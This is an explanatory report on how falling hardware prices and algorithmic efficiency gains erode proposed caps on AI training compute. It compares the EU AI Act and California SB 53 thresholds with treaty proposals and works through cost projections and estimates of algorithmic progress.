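# Falling training costs and the growing number of actors able to exceed a compute cap

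## What a compute cap limits and why passing it gets cheaper

A compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. So far such caps exist only as proposals, most of them drafts of international agreements. Supporters of caps expect future models to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and want to keep developers from building them until someone knows how to make them safe.

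Falling training costs make a compute cap harder to maintain. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better training methods need less computation for the same result. A model that only a handful of companies can afford to train today becomes affordable for many more firms, universities and governments within a few years. How long a cap could last depends on how fast these two trends continue, who could then afford to break the rule, and whether inspectors could still find them.

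### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of training, these numbers are close to random. The developer's computers then pass text through the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model predicts each next token, the computers compare the prediction with the actual token, and after every batch of text they adjust the parameters slightly so that the predictions improve. The average error of the predictions is called the loss, and a lower loss means a better model.

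All of this is arithmetic, so one can count it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model produces its guess, and in about four more when the computers work out the adjustment. That gives the usual rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

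Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 2 trillion tokens (2 × 10^12) takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the calculation counts just those parameters.

FLOP here measures a total, like kilometres on an odometer, not a speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100, a common chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At full speed, the invented run would occupy about 6,300 of these chips for a week, or 630 for ten weeks. In practice it would take about twice as many, since chips in a large cluster seldom run much above half their rated speed. Because chips differ so much, analysts often express a cluster's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a faster successor to the A100) that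 would have the same processing speed.

Counting training compute requires deciding where training ends. After the long first stage, pretraining, developers train the model further on narrower tasks. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining alone, because the later stages usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Other firms also often repeat such work on a finished model, which would require a new measurement each time. Yet they cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their advice is now outdated, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and what succeeds is reinforced, has become a full second stage of training, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lawmakers in both the European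 Union and California chose to count the later stages.

### Why the proposals limit compute and not ability

Supporters of a cap worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. That is the main reason they use compute as a proxy. A developer knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before training begins, so a regulator can estimate the compute in advance and forbid the run.

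Forecasts only partly fill that gap. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from the compute used to train it, but its abilities are much harder to predict from its loss. A model whose loss has been falling smoothly may become able to solve coding problems rather suddenly, and few people could have predicted at what loss this would happen.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments must stop a dangerous model before anyone has trained it. Afterwards, governments would have to control every computer that might run the model as well as those that might train another, which would require far more intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat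 to human survival. Readers can accept the narrower point about enforcement without sharing that view, since a finished model is a file and files are easy to copy.

Heim and Koessler also point to practical merits of using compute as the measure. It is inexpensive to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning a developer's secrets. A compute limit is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. And since compute costs money, the limit doesn't affect small developers, at least at first.

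They argue, however, for using compute as a filter. They call it a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk, and conclude that regulators should use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then use tests of the finished model to decide what the developer must do. A cap relies much more heavily on the same proxy. It rules out harmless models that are large and permits dangerous models trained with less compute. Supporters of a cap accept the first error for the sake of caution, but the second grows over time.

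Late in 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit. Each developer would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In response, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The advantage of a loss limit over a compute cap is that it treats two developers alike if they reach the same loss, even if one needs only a tenth of the other's compute. But loss describes the raw model after pretraining and doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan favours shared measures but still sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss also looks harder to verify, because an inspector can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the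 hours they ran, but a loss figure has to come from inside the company. Compute therefore remains easier to measure for an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

The FLOP figures in several existing laws are reporting thresholds, not caps. A developer who passes one takes on legal duties but may continue training.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It can avoid these further duties by convincing the Commission that the model is less capable than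 the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. An amending law of 2026 delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but left the 10^25 presumption in place. Since August 2026 the Commission can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The power to keep a model off the market differs from a compute cap because no amount of compute triggers it by itself.

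California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later stages of training. The developer of such a model must publish a report on it at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not limit the size of training runs. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and in November *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still counted it as the only state law that binds frontier developers. An order the governor signed in September asks state agencies for ideas on independent audits and emergency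 shutdown, among other things, and may lead to further rules.

According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold, and a draft federal bill would too. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for it. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 presidential order, issued when no model on the market had used that much compute. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

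Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could also let developers train more capable and riskier models without reaching California's threshold. That has probably happened. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a statement in Kaplan's article that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. One reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Even so, some of the most capable models of 2026 seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

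Two detailed proposals set actual caps. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The ban covers developing, possessing and using systems above the higher threshold, for civilian or military purposes. The proposal defines FLOP as 32-bit operations only, but developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, so on a literal reading much of that training would not count. California's wording avoids this problem.

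Two years later, Scher and colleagues chose the same deliberately cautious cap of 10^24 FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. Their ban applies to new training, so people could keep using existing models. Their proposal would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The cap is strict by current standards, at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that the public can download, took roughly four times as much compute as the cap allows, and training OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took roughly five times as much.

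When training becomes more efficient, the two kinds of rule need different changes. California has told its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 so that they continue to describe models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As that frontier moves, the threshold could reasonably go up or down, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. Efficiency puts riskier models below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But it also brings smaller developers above the threshold, and their models may by then be harmless compared with the newest ones, which is a reason to raise it. A cap is meant to keep everyone below a certain level of ability, the capability ceiling, which does not change when methods improve. Efficiency gains are therefore only a reason to lower a cap, and Miotti's treaty provides for meetings at least once a year to review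 the limits, in the expectation that states will have to lower them.

### From money to operations to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how training gets cheaper. A developer invests i dollars in compute. The money pays for a number of operations, b, and the operations yield a model with performance p, which stands for something directly measurable such as loss:

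b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

The function f_h describes hardware price-performance, the operations that a developer gets per dollar. The function f_a describes algorithmic efficiency, the ability that a model reaches for a given amount of training compute. "Algorithm" is a loose word here and takes in the design of the model and the whole recipe for training it. Putting the first function inside the second gives

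p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Better chips let the same i buy a larger b, and better methods let the same b yield a higher p.

Pilz and colleagues derive two effects from this. The access effect is that a given performance requires less investment each year. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance each year. Both effects come from the same change, which on a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side shifts the whole curve up and to the left.

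The access effect can be large. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of 200, or nearly 4 per year. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3 per year, though this figure is the vendor's own. Both falls combine cheaper chips with better methods. Both also concern performance that was no longer remarkable by the time it became cheap, so they don't show how fast prices fall for the most advanced models.

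The model also assumes that developers have enough data to train on and, in its basic form, that everyone gets the improvements at the same time, though leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Large training runs are also difficult engineering, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, and need skilled people as well as money. An "able actor" here means an organisation or state that has the money, chips and skill for a dangerous run, whether or not it wants one. The access effect increases the number of actors with enough money, but the need for chips and skill may keep the number of able actors well below that.

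In Pilz and colleagues' model, which they did not build to study caps, a cap is an upper limit on b. A developer who obeys the cap can spend no more than the price of the permitted operations, however rich the developer is and however cheap chips become. For such developers, the cap therefore removes the part of the performance effect that comes from hardware.

The cap does not limit f_a. With b held at the cap, p still rises whenever f_a improves, so the best legal model gets better each year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this about their own proposal: by the time their agreement came into effect, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable, "potentially much more", than one trained with the same compute when they wrote. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms.

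### A fixed number of FLOP and a fixed level of ability

The cost of passing the cap is easy to confuse with the cost of reaching the capability ceiling. Passing the cap takes only a run slightly larger than the law allows. The cap exists to prevent the ceiling run, which is the cheapest run that would produce a model at the capability ceiling. A sensible cap is set well below the ceiling run because nobody knows exactly where danger begins.

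Let h be the factor by which hardware price-performance grows each year, and a the factor by which better algorithms shrink the ceiling run each year. If both stay constant, simple division gives the two costs. A cap set at a fixed number of FLOP always stands for the same number of operations, so after t years only the price per operation has changed:

cost of passing the cap(t) = cost(0) / h^t

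The ceiling run itself shrinks. After t years it needs a^t times fewer operations, and each of them costs h^t times less:

cost of the ceiling run(t) = cost(0) / (h × a)^t

An example with round numbers shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling run needs 10^26 FLOP today, and 10^24 FLOP costs $1 million. Let h be 1.4, or a doubling about every two years, and let a be 3, the yearly rate Scher and colleagues use. Estimates of both vary, and those of a vary widely.

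| Years from now | FLOP for the ceiling run | Cost of the ceiling run | Cost of a run at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $24 million | $710,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.7 million | $510,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.3 million | $360,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $320,000 | $260,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $77,000 | $190,000 |

At the start, passing the cap is cheap but of little use to anyone who wants a dangerous model, because the ceiling is a hundred times higher. Over five years, the price of passing the cap falls by a factor of about 5, and the price of the ceiling run falls by a factor of about 1,300. With better hardware alone, the price of the ceiling run would take almost 14 years to fall from $100 million to $1 million, but with both trends together it takes a little over three.

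Somewhere between the fourth and the fifth year something else happens. The ceiling run drops below 10^24 FLOP, and from then on a developer can reach the ceiling without breaking the law. The cap still stands, and every developer may be obeying it, but it no longer protects what it was meant to protect. If R is the number of FLOP that the ceiling run needs at the start and C is the cap, this happens after

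t = log(R / C) / log(a)

years. In the example that is log(100) / log(3), or 4.2 years. With a = 2 it would be 6.6 years, and with a = 10 exactly two.

The factor h does not appear in the last formula. Cheaper chips let more people who are willing to break the law afford the ceiling run, but only better algorithms can make it legal. If a government could freeze algorithms but not chips, its cap would never become obsolete, though breaking it would cost less every year. Freezing chips but not algorithms would not change the date on which the protection ends.

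The formulas treat progress as steady, though it sometimes comes in jumps, and they assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size. They cover only the final run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. The variable a is a catch-up rate, the yearly factor by which the compute needed to repeat an ability already reached falls. Researchers can measure it only for abilities that some model already has, so if the ceiling lies above every existing model, its catch-up rate is an extrapolation. The frontier rate, the yearly factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of compute in the most advanced models, can't simply be substituted because the two rates may differ.

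Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but within four years the ban would cover work that is routine today in universities and small firms. To keep the hundredfold margin of the example, they would have to divide the cap by 3 every year, which would bring it to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years. That is close to the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training, without banning it, and well below 10^23 FLOP, the amount that the European Commission associates with models of one billion parameters.

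A falling cap would keep the ceiling run illegal but would not make it more expensive. The number of actors able to carry out the run could keep growing, and the run would fit on fewer and fewer chips. Inspectors can reliably find computing clusters only above a certain size, the detection floor. Once a ceiling run fits on a cluster smaller than that, they can no longer count on catching someone who attempts it. The time until then is the cap's enforcement lifetime. It depends on h as well as a, because better chips also let a smaller cluster do the same work.

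## How fast computing power gets cheaper

Hardware improvement is the easier to measure of the two trends that make a ceiling run cheaper. Most of the recent estimates of h, the yearly growth factor of hardware price-performance, lie between 1.3 and 1.5. These are averages over several years, and most are based on the purchase price of chips. But in 2026 hourly rental prices for chips rose, and for a time many customers could not find any to rent.

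### What counts as the price

The simplest measure divides a chip's speed by its purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does this for calculations with 32-bit numbers, and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. To train a large model, chips also need servers, fast connections to each other, storage, a power supply and a building. One Epoch AI series includes some of these costs by dividing the price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server by eight.

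That gives speed per dollar. Operations per dollar also depend on how long the chip is assumed to work. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) spreads the purchase price over two years. For chips available only for rent, it starts from the cloud price and subtracts an assumed profit margin of 40%. Assuming a longer life lowers the cost of each operation but does not affect the growth rate, as long as the assumption is the same for every chip.

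The estimated cost of a single run depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, would take about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000. In October 2026 the chip rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Many cloud companies prefer to rent for at least a year, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives $2.35 an hour for such contracts in March.

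| How the developer pays for 1,000 H100s | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Buys the chips | $26 million |
| Rents them for a full year | $21 million |
| Rents them for 29 days | $1.9 million |
| Owns them already and counts 29 days of a two-year life | $1.0 million |
| Owns them already and counts 29 days of a four-year life | $520,000 |

The rows for buyers and owners cover just the cost of chips. Electricity would add only about $70,000, assuming one kilowatt per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Servers, networking and buildings would add much more.

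The last two rows apply to a company with a large cluster. They probably don't apply to someone who means to break a cap, because a cloud provider might notice the run and report it. That person has to buy chips, and so needs far more money at the start, though some of it comes back if the chips can be resold. Buying fewer chips and training for longer lowers the upfront cost. With 100 chips, the same run takes almost ten months, but the chips cost only $2.6 million.

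### The long-run rate

Epoch AI's 2023 study covers 47 chips that researchers have used for machine learning since 2010. Among the 33 with usable prices, operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The uncertainty range of 1.6 to 2.9 years corresponds to yearly factors of 1.54 to 1.27.

Later figures stay within that range. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 1.4, but takes it from Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) and earlier work on chip prices, so it adds no new evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1.5 for computing hardware in general over six decades. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026, updated in November) gives a doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or a factor of 1.3 a year,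 and places Nvidia's latest generation, Blackwell, on the same trend.

Epoch AI's most detailed series shows faster growth, at 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). It divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount that buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Because the series covers only three years and includes such a large jump, the estimate depends heavily on the start and end dates. But a longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is growth of about 50% a year.

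The same data show that computing gets cheaper mainly because new chips replace old ones. In constant dollars, an H100 bought at the end of 2025 offered only about 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023. A GB300 offered 2.3 times as much as an H100 bought at the same time. Buyers who can get only older chips therefore miss most of the improvement. Google's own chips offered almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but that figure is based on the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay more.

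Because the gains compound, a given number of operations becomes 14 times cheaper after ten years if the annual factor is 1.3, and 58 times cheaper if it is 1.5.

### A gain from shorter numbers

Training costs have fallen faster than these rates suggest, because the rates leave out most of the gain from lower precision, which means storing each number in fewer bits. Such numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles a chip's speed. The 2023 trend compares chips at 32 bits only. The newer series multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half the bits gets the same score.

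On average, the chips in Epoch AI's 2023 dataset ran 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Shorter numbers alone would make chips only 2 and 4 times as fast, respectively. Much of the rest of the gain came from circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the main work in training, which chipmakers introduced alongside the shorter formats. Altogether, lower precision sped chips up by as much as three to nine years of ordinary progress would.

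The gain from shorter number formats cannot go on for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and after that only two remain. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Training often needs longer numbers than running a finished model does, because rounding makes the model less accurate. Epoch AI concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that the formats have little or no room to shrink further. A forecast that extends the past fall in training prices would count this gain a second time, so a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is the better guide for the years ahead.

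Memory could further slow the fall in the price of computing power. In the 2023 data, the capacity and speed of a chip's memory doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. If memory keeps lagging, chips will spend more time waiting for data, and their advertised speed will overstate the speed a buyer gets.

### Rents and the memory shortage of 2026

GPU rents fell at first, as the trend would suggest. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, an article on a vendor's blog, cites an index in which the hourly rent for an H100 fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, most observers expected rents to fall further once the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, the rent on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%.

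Rents kept rising after that. The October transaction price of $2.74 comes from a different index, so it doesn't continue the SemiAnalysis series exactly, but list prices also rose. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's rate for reserved blocks of H100s went from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised rent for the newest generation of chips more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026, from $2.12 to $5.45, although the mix of chips on offer may also have changed. Only the oldest chips got cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06.

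SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mostly to demand for running models, especially image and video generators and AI agents that work through long tasks. Scarce memory made the shortage worse. AI chips use a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, and only three companies make most of it. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from 52% of AI chip designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Ordinary server memory became scarce too, and in early 2026 its contract prices were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers then raised prices by more than the increase in their parts costs. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters, which left even fewer chips to rent.

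The purchase price of old chips has hardly moved either. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the chip rental company Spheron, found H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, and Epoch AI puts the 2023 price at $30,000.

So the long trend held for buyers of new chips at least until the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's sales series stops. In the following year, people renting H100s got fewer operations per dollar. The trend has had flat stretches before, so one bad year does not overturn it. But a factor such as 1.4 does not reliably predict the change over any particular two or three years, which matters because a cap might last only a few years.

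### When money does not buy chips

During the shortage, offering more money did not always get a buyer chips. By March 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Even 64 H100s or H200s (a later version with more memory) were hard to find, and half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had sold out. Large AI companies sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips and renew the ones for older clusters before anyone else can rent them, so a newcomer offering the same price per chip has to wait.

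Export controls are a harder barrier. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Trade statistics also show signs of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. China also makes its own chips, though Huawei's accounted for only about 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025.

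Elsewhere, access depends largely on decisions made in a few countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that most states cannot realistically train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

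Scarcity and export controls matter more for larger runs. A month-long run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1,000 H100s, about 0.15% of the median estimate of chips smuggled into China. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need 100,000, or 15%. These barriers can therefore keep a large ceiling run out of reach for actors who could pay for it, but they offer much less protection once better algorithms have made the run small.

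### Prices under a cap

A cap would remove the demand for the largest training runs, but their chips might not flood the market. No cap exists, so the evidence for this is indirect and comes from the market of 2026. The demand that SemiAnalysis describes comes mostly from people using models, and proposals such as Scher and colleagues' would let them keep using the existing ones. Chips from training clusters could serve that demand. Old chips have also kept their value surprisingly well. Some customers have renewed H100 contracts at the rate they agreed two or three years earlier, and some of the renewals run until 2028.

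Still, a strict cap could lower the value of used H100s more than that of new chips. SemiAnalysis notes that the newest systems are best for running many large models, but H100s can remain the best value for training, and the cap would rule out some of that training. Demand for running models might also weaken if customers no longer expected better ones.

Whether lawbreakers would benefit from the surplus depends on how governments handle it. If owners could sell their chips freely, lower prices would help anyone trying to build a secret cluster. But if the law required all but small quantities of chips to be kept in monitored facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose, smugglers could charge more than before even if the legal price collapsed.

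Over a longer period, a cap could also slow the improvement of chips, even without limits on their production. AI companies pay for each new generation partly because they expect to train better models on it, and chipmakers with fewer such customers would have less reason to invest. If a cap halved the price of computing at once but reduced h from 1.4 to 1.2, for example, computing would be cheaper than without the cap for about four and a half years and more expensive after that.

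## How fast algorithms reduce the computing a model needs

Better algorithms lower the cost of a ceiling run much faster than better chips do. Hardware price-performance grows by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 a year, while the main estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60. In the earlier example, a yearly factor of 3 kept the ceiling run illegal for a little over four years, but a factor of 60 would keep it illegal for only about 13 months. The estimates differ partly because the data are thin and partly because researchers have been measuring different things.

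### The catch-up rate and the frontier rate

The catch-up rate concerns an ability that some model already has. Suppose the first model to reach a certain test score took F₀ FLOP, and t years later another developer reaches the same score with only F₁. The yearly factor is then

a = (F₀ / F₁)^(1/t)

If the first model took 10^25 FLOP and a model released 18 months later took 10^24, the catch-up rate is 10^(1/1.5), or a factor of about 4.6 per year. The calculation needs only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

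The frontier rate concerns the most advanced models. If a developer trains a record-setting model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 8 × 10^26 for the same result, the frontier rate is 4. The second figure has to be estimated, because nobody did the larger run with the older methods and nobody would pay for it now. Researchers usually train several models of different sizes with the same recipe, measure how performance grows with compute, and extrapolate.

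Followers usually need less compute than leaders, for reasons that have little to do with the pace of invention. They can copy published methods. They can also train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), which gives them good training material that someone else paid a lot to produce. They know that the goal can be reached, which makes the spending easier to justify. Leaders also sometimes waste compute. A company in a hurry may use an enormous cluster to make up for mediocre methods, so the next company can appear far more efficient just by using competent ones.

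However, if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method there may replace a very large amount of compute. So catching up may not always be faster, though most evidence suggests it is.

### Estimates from loss, test scores and prices

The estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, the compute needed halves every seven or eight months. They used language models from 2012 to 2023 and tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and datasets.

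That estimate covers pretraining only, and its data end before reinforcement learning became a full second stage of training. Since then, loss has tracked usefulness somewhat less closely. The forum post *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (May 2025) guessed that progress in loss alone had been somewhat slower than a factor of 3 over the previous two or three years. Companies had turned to reinforcement learning and better data, which may improve a model's performance on actual tasks much more than its loss.

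*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures ability with test scores instead. Few benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, cover a long period, because a test that separates this year's models is often too easy for next year's. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model an ability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, choosing the numbers that best reproduced the scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, even though many of the tests that challenge GPT-5 would have been useless for older models.

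They then assumed a simple relation between a model's ability C and its training compute F:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe. They found three such families, all of them generations of Meta's Llama models with four members each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

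exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which Llama family k comes from. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A low k raises the estimate, because if compute adds little to ability, better algorithms must account for most of the progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of Llama 3.1 and could not explain why it differs so much from its predecessors, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

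The formula also treats an improvement as saving the same share of compute at every scale. If new methods save a larger share in a run of 10^25 FLOP than in one of 10^21, a single yearly factor doesn't describe either run well. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the savings vary with scale.

Their central estimate of 6 is closer to a frontier rate than to a catch-up rate because it tracks the most capable models and excludes distilled ones, which benefit from the compute used to train their teachers. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, they got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. In an appendix, they also measured catch-up directly and found factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. They trusted those figures less because they had few models to compare.

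Prices for using models provide another, indirect check. In a November 2025 study, Gundlach (who also worked on *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*) and others found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then compared only open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms.

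Gundlach's group measured the cost of completing the test. Many other estimates of falling prices use the price per token, which has dropped by far more. This overstates the savings because newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question.

A model that is cheap to run may still be expensive to train, because a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of text. So the figure of 3 is only a weak reason to doubt the highest estimates of the catch-up rate.

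### Scher's direct measurement

Scher, who led the writing of the treaty proposal that assumes a factor of 3, came to think that figure much too low for catching up. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), he estimated a factor of 16 to 60 per year for 2023 to 2025. He presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

Scher took training compute figures from Epoch AI's database, after correcting some entries that looked wrong. He measured ability by the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He then set minimum scores at every five points from 5 to 65. For each minimum, he went through the models that reached it in order of release and kept only those that had used less training compute than every earlier one. He plotted the compute of the remaining models against their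 release dates, using a scale where each step in compute is a power of ten, and fitted a straight line. A slope of minus one means that the compute needed to reach that score falls tenfold in a year.

The results for the middle of the range vary a great deal:

| Minimum score | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
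| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |

Scores of 5 to 15 gave factors between 11 and 70. Each score of 50 or above had at most two record-setters, so Scher gave those scores no weight in his average. The median of all the slopes is a factor of 16, and the average, weighted by how much he trusted the result at each score, is 57, which he rounded to 60.

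The estimated 30,000-fold yearly improvement at a score of 45 is unreliable. The line for that score starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an exceptional amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute, according to available estimates. As Scher noted, nobody had discovered algorithms ten times more efficient in that week. The line also covers less than seven months, so converting it to a yearly rate magnifies any error. Leaving out that score lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but barely changes the median, so the median of 16 is the better summary of his data.

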